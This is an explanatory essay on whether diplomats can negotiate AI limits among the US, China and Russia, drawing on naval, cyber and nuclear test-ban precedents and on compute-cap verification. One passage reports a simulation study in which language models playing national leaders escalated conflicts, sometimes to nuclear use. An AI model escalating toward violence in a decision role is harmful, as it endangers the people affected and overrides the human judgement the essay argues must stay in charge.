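# Diplomats as negotiators in the AI competition between the United States, China and Russia

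## What diplomats do and what there is to negotiate about AI

Diplomacy is how governments deal with one another through official representatives. Negotiation is the part in which those representatives try to settle terms that each side will accept and keep. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of formal talks between the United States and China after November 2023, when the two governments recognised a need to discuss its risks. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) describe a first official meeting in Geneva six months later and a joint undertaking by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. They call the results modest. By the end of November 2026, President Donald Trump had met Xi three times in a year, and on the last occasion President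 Vladimir Putin of Russia joined them for a three-way summit. The three governments still have no binding agreement that limits AI.

### From a leader's aim to an approved text

Before diplomats start negotiating an agreement between states, a leader has usually decided that it is worth having and roughly what it should achieve. In April 2009, for example, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced that their governments would negotiate a replacement for an expiring treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

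Ministries then argue over the government's position. Defence officials want to protect particular weapons, intelligence agencies know what they could detect, and the foreign ministry tries to combine their views into one position. The government then gives its negotiators instructions, which are written limits on what they may offer or accept. These commonly include an opening position, some concessions the delegation may make on its own authority, and points on which it must consult the capital.

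The delegation bargains within those limits, sometimes for years. Much of the work is drafting. Each side writes proposals, the two sides mark the wording they dispute, and they trade concessions on one passage for concessions on another. If the delegations get stuck, leaders may open a back channel, a secret official line of communication between themselves or their envoys that bypasses the formal talks. Experts and former officials can also try out ideas in unofficial meetings, where nobody can commit a government and a bad idea therefore does little harm. These meetings are called Track Two, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend.

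Before anyone signs, lawyers settle whether a verb creates a duty ("shall") or only an aspiration ("should"), whether the versions in two languages match, and how a party may leave. Each country then approves the agreement at home. Obama and Medvedev signed the New START treaty in Prague in April 2010; the US Senate consented that December by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty took effect in February 2011. Senate consent requires two thirds of the senators present, so a US treaty negotiator is also bargaining indirectly with senators.

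Leaders can skip most of this when they want only a political statement. The AI talks of 2026 have mostly taken place at the top of the sequence, and the remaining work is in the lower stages. After the November summit in Shenzhen, the Fudan University scholar Wu Xinbo argued in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that working teams on both sides should now put the leaders' understandings into practice.

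Negotiations involve people from several professions. Career diplomats belong to a permanent service, work for successive governments, and bring languages, drafting skill and knowledge of what earlier talks produced. Political envoys are chosen because a leader trusts them, and counterparts listen because they believe the envoy can secure that leader's agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a political appointee, has been the US side's public representative in the AI dialogue, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described September's exchanges on AI as part of US-China economic and trade consultations. Technical experts tell a delegation what a proposed rule would cover and whether anyone could detect a breach. Soldiers know what their forces could give up, and they would have to carry out most military limits. Some people fit two of these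 descriptions. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team for New START, was a political appointee with decades of experience in arms control.

### Norms, limits and checks

The commitments from such talks vary in how much they require of a state. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it need not be legally binding. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was an attempt to establish one. According to the Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024), 45 countries backed it in November 2023, but Russia and China did not. Camp and Bachman give a later total of 55.

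A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

Arms control goes further, in that rivals agree to limit weapons or how they are used, to reduce the risk of war or the harm it would cause. The standard recent example is New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

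A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. It can contain arms control, a confidence-building measure or something unrelated to weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, for example, has a protocol banning blinding laser weapons.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz give a good example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, but their warheads differed, so experts could build a detector that told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, with little disruption to the inspected base.

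### Three unequal rivals

The United States leads in the most capable AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, from the US company Anthropic, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

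Other measures differ sharply. On the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best public US model scored 65 points in that same report and the best Chinese model 47. A month earlier, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* had reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic. The gap is 28 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on the test. Strong models score closer together on some tests than on others, and Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A lag in months, averaged over more than two years of releases, is a steadier guide, although individual models' rankings still change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3, from the Beijing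 startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

The American advantage looks larger in chips, partly because Washington protects it with export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, remains the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese chip-makers were "probably many years behind", but he is a party to the dispute and offered no measurement. Chinese firms are ordering few H200s as they try to build their own supply, and DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

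Russia has no laboratory of this rank. Its best-known developers, the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, make language models mainly for Russian users. Russia matters in AI talks partly because it and the United States hold the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads, so any understanding about AI and nuclear weapons that leaves Russia out covers only part of the danger. It is also at war with Ukraine, whose officials have described Russian attack drones with onboard target recognition. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) observes that, with autonomous systems in general, it is hard to know from outside how far a human controls any given strike.

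Russia's remaining asset is its place in UN bodies. It has a permanent seat and a veto in the Security Council, and the CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text by objecting. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaigning organisations, blames years of stalemate largely on "some states" that used this rule to block progress. Russia also courts other states' votes. In *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence to outcompete strategic rivals*, Cimmino and Michta (2024) count nineteen military cooperation agreements that Russia signed in sub-Saharan Africa over about a decade, and say these partly explain why much of Africa declined to condemn the invasion of Ukraine at the UN in March 2022.

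### What the talks could cover

Autonomous weapons have the longest diplomatic history of the possible subjects for negotiation. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the lack of a mandate for binding rules and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations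 a month earlier.

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi dealt with the last step, the control of the weapons themselves. The earlier steps raise harder questions, because software can sort the warnings and options that reach a president without having the power to launch. Fujimoto and Benz point to a 2022 US Defense Department strategy that uses AI to organise and analyse information for commanders. One of its five lines of effort brings nuclear command and control into the plan.

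As Bessent describes it, the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is broader than the Biden–Xi statement. He said that "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official name for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Somebody will have to decide which military actions count as major.

Serious incidents with advanced models are a newer subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House announcement that a bilateral dialogue would meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covered a speech about the dialogue that Bessent gave before the Shenzhen meeting. He said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and he expected them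 to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Both are confidence-building measures that don't stop companies from training models, which probably made them easier to accept. Exchanging testing practice is more delicate than setting up the channel, because a government that explains how it tests for a dangerous ability may also reveal what it has found.

Chips are different because Washington imposes its controls alone. China can negotiate for relief from them, but the question is what it would give in return. This invites linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. The timing was awkward in November, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*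 reports that Bessent's Treasury and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's department both helped draft the curbs. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

### The argument for diplomats

The case for giving diplomats a leading part in these talks rests on three premises:

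1. Some restraints would leave all the rivals better off.
2. Reaching them takes skills that diplomats have.
3. Those skills work for AI as they did for earlier technologies.

The idea of mutual benefit has a long history in arms control. Fujimoto and Benz take it from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can share an interest in avoiding some of its outcomes. Suppose two nuclear powers are each considering letting software order a launch. Whichever does so may gain a few minutes, but if both do, an error on either side could start a war that neither wanted. If both keep a human in charge, they give up those minutes and avoid that risk. An agreement to keep humans in charge therefore falls within the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

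Experiments give some support to the worry about error. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. A study of 12 later models found similar behaviour. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they show that the failure is possible but are weak evidence of how often a current military system would fail.

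Doubt about this premise comes mostly from the side that is ahead. In 2023, Nathaniel Fick, then US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, told senators worried about Russia's and China's absence from rule-making that "sometimes it's important to simply run faster than your competitor". Similarly, Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. This objection is strong against any restraint that slows the leading country down, but much weaker against a rule on who may order a nuclear launch, because a seven-month lead in language models does not protect anyone from a mistaken launch.

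Cimmino and Michta judge that personal diplomacy demands psychological competence, including a sense of a counterpart's quirks and biases, but they don't test whether career diplomats have more of it than a president's friend or a trade negotiator. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that such skill is enough. Writing for a machine-learning conference, they argue that AI researchers must take a leading role because nobody has yet fully understood or formally defined the problems that military AI raises. They want researchers to work with arms-control diplomats rather than replace them.

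They also doubt that the old methods would work for AI. Following a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, and that the technology can change during a slow negotiation. Kissinger and Allison also thought AI was harder to control because small laboratories can advance it. That argument is less convincing for frontier models, which depend on the chips that the United States restricts.

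Their strongest objection is about verification. Nuclear agreements relied on physical measurements, and AI so far has no equivalent. This is most a problem for limits on what a model may do. Fujimoto and Benz themselves suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures could be useful sooner. A channel for reporting incidents, for example, does not depend on physical measurements.

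## Deciding what a rule covers and how it can be checked

How well a government can check compliance with an agreement depends largely on what the agreement limits, which negotiators usually settle early. A rule may limit objects, such as ships, missiles or computer chips. It may limit conduct, meaning what a state does with the tools it has, such as hacking foreign companies to steal from them. Or it may limit decisions by specifying who may make them, such as who may order the launch of a nuclear weapon.

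An AI agreement could cover objects, conduct or decisions, and governments have tried all three kinds of rule on other technologies. Inspectors can count objects. Conduct usually leaves evidence with the victim, who must then work out who was responsible and why. Decisions are made inside a government's own system, and foreigners may never learn who or what made them.

### Objects: battleships and cruisers

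In November 1921 delegations from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to slow a race to build battleships. Money was a main motive. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, notes that the navy was the largest single expense in both the Japanese and American national budgets. Politics also helped, because the three biggest naval powers had for the moment settled their differences, especially over China, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

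The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 gave each navy a maximum total weight of capital ships, which were mainly battleships and battlecruisers, and another for aircraft carriers. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints the full text, with these totals:

| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
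| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals applied to the fleets that would emerge as old ships wore out. Until then, the treaty named the ships each navy could keep, including 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. Those three navies had to sink, break up or convert into targets almost all their other capital ships. They had six months to make the ships unfit to fight and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

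A limit in tons means little unless everyone weighs ships in the same way. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Filling the fuel tanks can add thousands of tons. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the complete ship, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Because fuel didn't count, navies with distant territories could build ships for long voyages without giving up guns or armour to stay under the limit. The drafters also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds, because the metric ton is slightly lighter.

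The treaty had no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and to give the ship's standard displacement, its length and breadth at the waterline, and its draft (its depth in the water). These dimensions made it hard to lie much about the weight. Suppose a government declared a hull 600 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draft of 30 feet. A box of that size holds 1.8 million cubic feet. A battleship's hull tapers, so it fills roughly 60 per cent of the box, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. The ship therefore displaces about 31,000 tons, an estimate that a naval attaché with a good view of the harbour could also make.

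Smaller frauds were possible. Italy declared its cruiser *Gorizia* at 10,000 tons, but when the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over that figure.

The treaty's coverage caused more trouble than cheating did. It defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines had to stay below both thresholds, but a navy could build as many as it liked. American Foreign Relations describes admirals rushing to build cruisers that fell just under the line. GlobalSecurity.org's *Treaty Cruiser* observes that the limit also became a minimum, because US naval designers had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the distances of the Pacific. Hansard for 1926 records the First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman,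 telling Parliament that Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, which it had started later.

In 1927 TIME counted 14 of the new large cruisers for Britain, four for Japan, three for France and two for Italy, while the United States had two under construction. Each cost about $10 million. A conference in Geneva that summer tried and failed to extend the limits to cruisers. Hall (1982) judges that British–American relations then reached their lowest point.

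Part of the difficulty was that the navies wanted cruisers for different jobs. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that the Americans wanted a fairly small number of heavily armed ships to scout for and escort their battle fleet. The British wanted many lighter ones to police an empire, and the Japanese wanted many heavily armed ones to make up for their smaller allowance of battleships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, improved the definition by dividing cruisers into heavy and light classes, mainly by gun size. It limited both classes but let each navy have more of the kind it preferred.

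None of this kept Japan in the system. Its government gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, as the text allowed, and its delegates walked out of further talks on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute treats the walkout as the end of interwar naval limitation. The other powers had known fairly well what Japan possessed, but by then Japan no longer wanted the agreement.

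### Conduct: stealing from companies

A rule on conduct forbids one way of using a tool without banning the tool itself. Obama and Xi announced such a rule at the White House on 25 September 2015, under which neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

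The new promise did not forbid ordinary espionage, such as American spying on Chinese ministries or the theft of US government records. Earlier that year, US officials had found that hackers they linked to China had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the federal government's personnel agency.

The rule also depended on purpose. Chinese hackers could copy the plans of a jet engine for the air force without breaking the promise, but not if they gave the same plans to a state-owned aircraft maker to help it win sales. To prove a breach, an accuser had to find the intrusion, identify the hackers, connect them to a government and show why they took the material. Even then, because the rule said "knowingly", the government could reply that it had not known.

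The best-known figures on compliance come from the US security company FireEye. In June 2016 it reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but that 13 such groups had still broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the announcement. Another company, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers it associated with the Chinese government had tried to get into at least seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms within about three weeks of the promise, starting the day after Xi and Obama spoke.

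By 2018 US officials were saying the restraint was over. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusation.

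Analysts disagree about why the numbers fell. One explanation is American pressure. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On this view, China made the promise in order to avoid the sanctions and then largely kept it for a time.

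That account is incomplete, because FireEye's own data show that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The company also pointed to changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have discouraged military hackers from stealing for private clients. Some of the decline may also have been in detection, because the Ministry of State Security took over more of the work from the military units and its hackers were harder to catch.

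The promise probably contributed to the quiet of late 2015 and 2016, but nobody can say how much, because compliance with a rule against hacking is hard to check. A country can be fairly confident that a rival has no battleship if it can't find one, but a company can't be nearly as sure that its network is free of hackers just because it has found none.

AI changes the evidence available for checking rules like this one. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had succeeded against roughly four. In 2015 a victim had to reconstruct an attack from what the hackers left behind in its network. When hackers rent a commercial model, the company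 that runs it may have a record of what they asked it to do. No company would have that record if they used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private machines.

### Decisions: ordering a nuclear launch

The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons concerns a decision made inside a command system. Two countries could have identical missiles, bunkers and radio masts, but in one a president hears the warning, consults advisers and gives the launch order, while in the other software assesses the warning and sends the order. Satellites would photograph the same buildings, and inspectors counting warheads would reach the same total. The countries would differ only in their code and procedures, which engineers could change without altering anything a satellite can see.

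One historical example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985 to ensure retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. Once senior officials had switched it on in a crisis, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Western public learned of Perimeter mainly from the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In the meantime, Moscow and Washington had signed two major treaties on nuclear missiles that put inspectors on each other's bases, but neither treaty dealt with who or what would give the order to launch.

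A government can't easily let foreigners inspect its nuclear command system, because a visitor who learns how launch orders travel also learns how to block them. It can publish its policy, as the US did in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Such statements help a rival's diplomats decide what to ask about, but they aren't evidence of how the system works.

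It is also hard to say what counts as a human decision. An officer who has three minutes to approve a recommendation he cannot examine decides only in a formal sense. Negotiators could ask, for example, for a minimum time for deliberation or a second source of warning that does not pass through the same software. That would improve the rule, but outsiders still couldn't check whether it was followed.

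Such an agreement can still be useful because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. Few want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They are more tempted to do so when they fear that an enemy's first strike would kill them before they could reply, the fear that led to Perimeter. The promise is therefore likely to be less reliable in a crisis than in calm periods.

### China's definition of an autonomous weapon

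A ban on autonomous weapons would combine an object with a decision. The weapon is a physical thing, but it counts as autonomous because no person chooses each target. A great deal then depends on the definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China proposed five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
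- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It classed weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

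Hardly any existing weapon has all five features in China's definition. The Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, is a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. It is lethal and needs no operator after launch, but it attacks only radars and does not learn, so it falls outside the definition. Engineers could exclude many other weapons by adding an off switch. A weapon with all five features would attack anything and nobody could call it back, so it would be useless to most commanders and an army would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

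The drafters at Washington defined a capital ship as a warship that was over 10,000 tons *or* carried a gun of more than 8 inches, so a builder had to stay within both limits to escape the category. China's five tests work as if joined by *and*, so a weapon escapes by failing any one of them. A negotiator who adds another test therefore widens a ban if the test is joined by *or*, but narrows it if the test is joined by *and*.

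States may agree sooner if they start with a narrow ban, and the earlier protocol on blinding lasers prohibited a weapon before armies had put it into general use. But governments might then claim to have dealt with autonomous weapons while continuing to develop nearly all of them.

### Whether AI can be counted

The naval treaty was much easier to check than the promises about hacking or nuclear launch, so it matters whether AI offers anything comparable to count. Dodge and Hochberg argue that it does not. They call it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to a general-purpose technology. In their example, a single model does legal work, phishing and protein design on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and the article holds that none of these can be inspected or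 capped. (Its footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part, with the two authors editing.)

They also argue that American courts would hold US companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China, being behind, would in their view also gain from anything that slowed the leader. They therefore want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing for as long as possible.

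People who favour talks often accept the technical part of this. In the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), Mark Esposito treated the Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing in May as a tentative start, but wrote: "Nuclear arsenals were countable. AI capabilities are not." He also thought the two governments had not yet defined a common problem. Trump, when asked whether the guardrails under discussion concerned biological, nuclear or cyber dangers, had answered, "Could be, yeah".

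Esposito is right about capabilities, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 get around the difficulty by counting the hardware that produces them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) sets out one version, based on a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. States would prohibit any training run that used more than a fixed amount of computation. To enforce this, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody used the chips for a prohibited run. Each state would do this at home and let others verify it.

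The number of chips matters because it limits how much training anyone can do:

training computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 chips running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The same run would take some 27 years with 100 chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds, and for how long, can therefore work out the largest training run the owner could have done there without reading any code.

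The chips are also easier to find than Dodge and Hochberg's argument implies. Barnett reports that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires some of this counting. They admit that chip controls leak, and cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, as well as Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They argue that the United States should enforce the controls more strictly, which it could do only by knowing where the chips go. Verifying a treaty would be harder, because an exporter has to track only its own products, whereas a treaty partner would also have to count, inside China, the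 chips that China makes for itself.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop developers from building the most advanced AI, so he has reason to hope such a scheme could succeed. But much of his paper is about how it could fail. Smuggled chips may leave no record for inspectors to follow. A government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open military data centres. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the size that requires monitoring. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end the chips' peaceful use.

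A cap on computation would also have an equivalent of the cruiser problem, since developers would put their effort into whatever it left uncounted. The most important uncounted factor is the efficiency of training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After three years, a developer could do within the cap what had once taken 27 times as much computation at the lowest rate, or 216,000 times as much at the highest. A fixed cap would soon stop limiting what developers could build, so the parties would have to keep lowering it or restrict research as well. The cap would also leave out the computation that a finished model uses while answering, which matters because some models do better when they run for longer.

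Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a related trade-off in deciding when to relax such a cap. A condition such as a date is easy for everyone to verify but may be a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe to develop, while one such as progress in safety research tracks the danger more accurately but is easier to dispute. Tonnage was a similar compromise, easy to measure but only a rough indicator of how well a ship would fight.

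The speed of construction also affects how much notice a party must give before withdrawing. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, and battleships took years to build. Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. He imagines the NATO countries and China as signatories, but not Russia.

Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear experience applies to AI at all. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Critics of the comparison raise the same points about private companies and rapid change as Kissinger and Allison. They add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the analogy still has several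 uses. It provides concepts for describing rivalry and encourages people to consider ambitious proposals, and people can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Some of the works she reviewed compare chips to uranium and plutonium, as physical inputs that governments can control.

That defence supports borrowing methods from nuclear agreements one at a time, but it doesn't show that any particular method will work. A technology with civilian uses can still be inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material in civilian power stations, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary chemical plants. In both cases, inspectors can look for a particular material or process. An inspector of AI chips would need a way to tell a prohibited training run from permitted work on the same machines. Barnett describes methods for this,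 but they have yet to be proven against a government determined to defeat them.

Dodge and Hochberg therefore go too far in saying that none of AI's inputs can be inspected or capped, since large collections of chips can be. Their point about use is much harder to answer. Counting chips can limit how a country trains its next model, but it doesn't reveal whether the country is using an existing model to write legal briefs or plan an attack.

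They are also right that an inventory of models would be of little use, because a trained model is a file. Barnett puts the largest openly available ones at around one terabyte, small enough for a portable hard drive, and he thinks a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps only a few in a single cluster. A limit on training is therefore most useful before anyone has built the model that the parties fear. If they sign afterwards, they have to monitor a much larger number of small machines.

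Rules about conduct or decisions never relied on an inventory, so the counting argument has little bearing on them. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is hard to verify because command systems are secret, as they were before AI.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating applies to all three kinds of rule. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty but lacked the political will to enforce them, so better inspection would not have helped. The same could happen with a limit on chips. Before negotiators spend years working out how to detect a breach, they need to ask their own governments how they would respond to one.

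## Who should negotiate: diplomats, technical experts or leaders' envoys

A government putting together a negotiating team has to divide the work between technical experts and diplomats. An engineer can estimate how likely inspectors are to catch a breach, but someone else has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough. The government also has to choose between a standing delegation, which follows instructions that several ministries have agreed on, and a personal envoy, who answers to the leader. These choices are independent, so a leader's envoy may be a physicist and a standing delegation may consist entirely of lawyers.

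### The scientists' plan for a nuclear test ban

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested hydrogen bombs, and fear of radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular in much of the world. The Soviet Union called for a ban. The Americans would not accept one unless they could detect secret tests, so President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists study detection before diplomats discussed a treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed.

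The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with specialists from four Western and four communist countries. James Fisk, a physicist and an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the American team. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which also included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The US government had told its scientists to stick to technical questions, while the Soviet government evidently expected political questions to come up too.

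Underground tests gave the experts the most trouble. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but one deep underground may leave only a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too. To tell the two apart, the experts relied mainly on the first movement of the ground. A bomb pushes outwards in every direction, so every seismometer should record an initial push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some instruments record a push while others record a pull. The method works only if that first movement is strong enough to show above the ground's constant background noise.

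The experts unanimously recommended a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. They thought it would identify most explosions of at least 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But 20 to 100 tremors of that size would remain unexplained each year, and inspectors would need to visit the sites. The experts left governments to decide who would order the visits and how many each country would have to admit. Eisenhower offered to start negotiations the day after the conference ended, and the treaty talks opened on 31 October.

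The technical agreement soon broke down. It relied on measurements from a single contained underground explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each step down the magnitude scale, so if a 5-kiloton bomb registers 0.3 of a step lower than expected, about twice as many earthquakes resemble it (10^0.3 ≈ 2), and inspectors have many more places to visit. American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959. Tsarapkin, who now led the Soviet negotiators, treated it as an attempt to reopen a settled matter.

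Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then raised the problem of concealment. He calculated that a bomb in the middle of a huge underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less. In theory the signal could shrink by a factor of about 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Nobody had tried it, and digging a large enough hole would have been an enormous job. (A small test in a salt cavity in 1966 reduced the signal by a factor of about 70.) The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, had to explain the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. He later recalled his embarrassment, because presenting it implied that Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale.

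By that December, sixteen months after the unanimous report, scientists from the two sides could no longer agree on a joint assessment of underground tests. Eisenhower publicly complained about "politically guided" Soviet experts.

The scientists had done competent work with the data they had, but their governments had treated a provisional estimate as the basis for a treaty without first agreeing how much uncertainty they would tolerate. Every new measurement then helped either the supporters or the opponents of a ban, and the scientists who presented it became advocates whether they wanted to or not.

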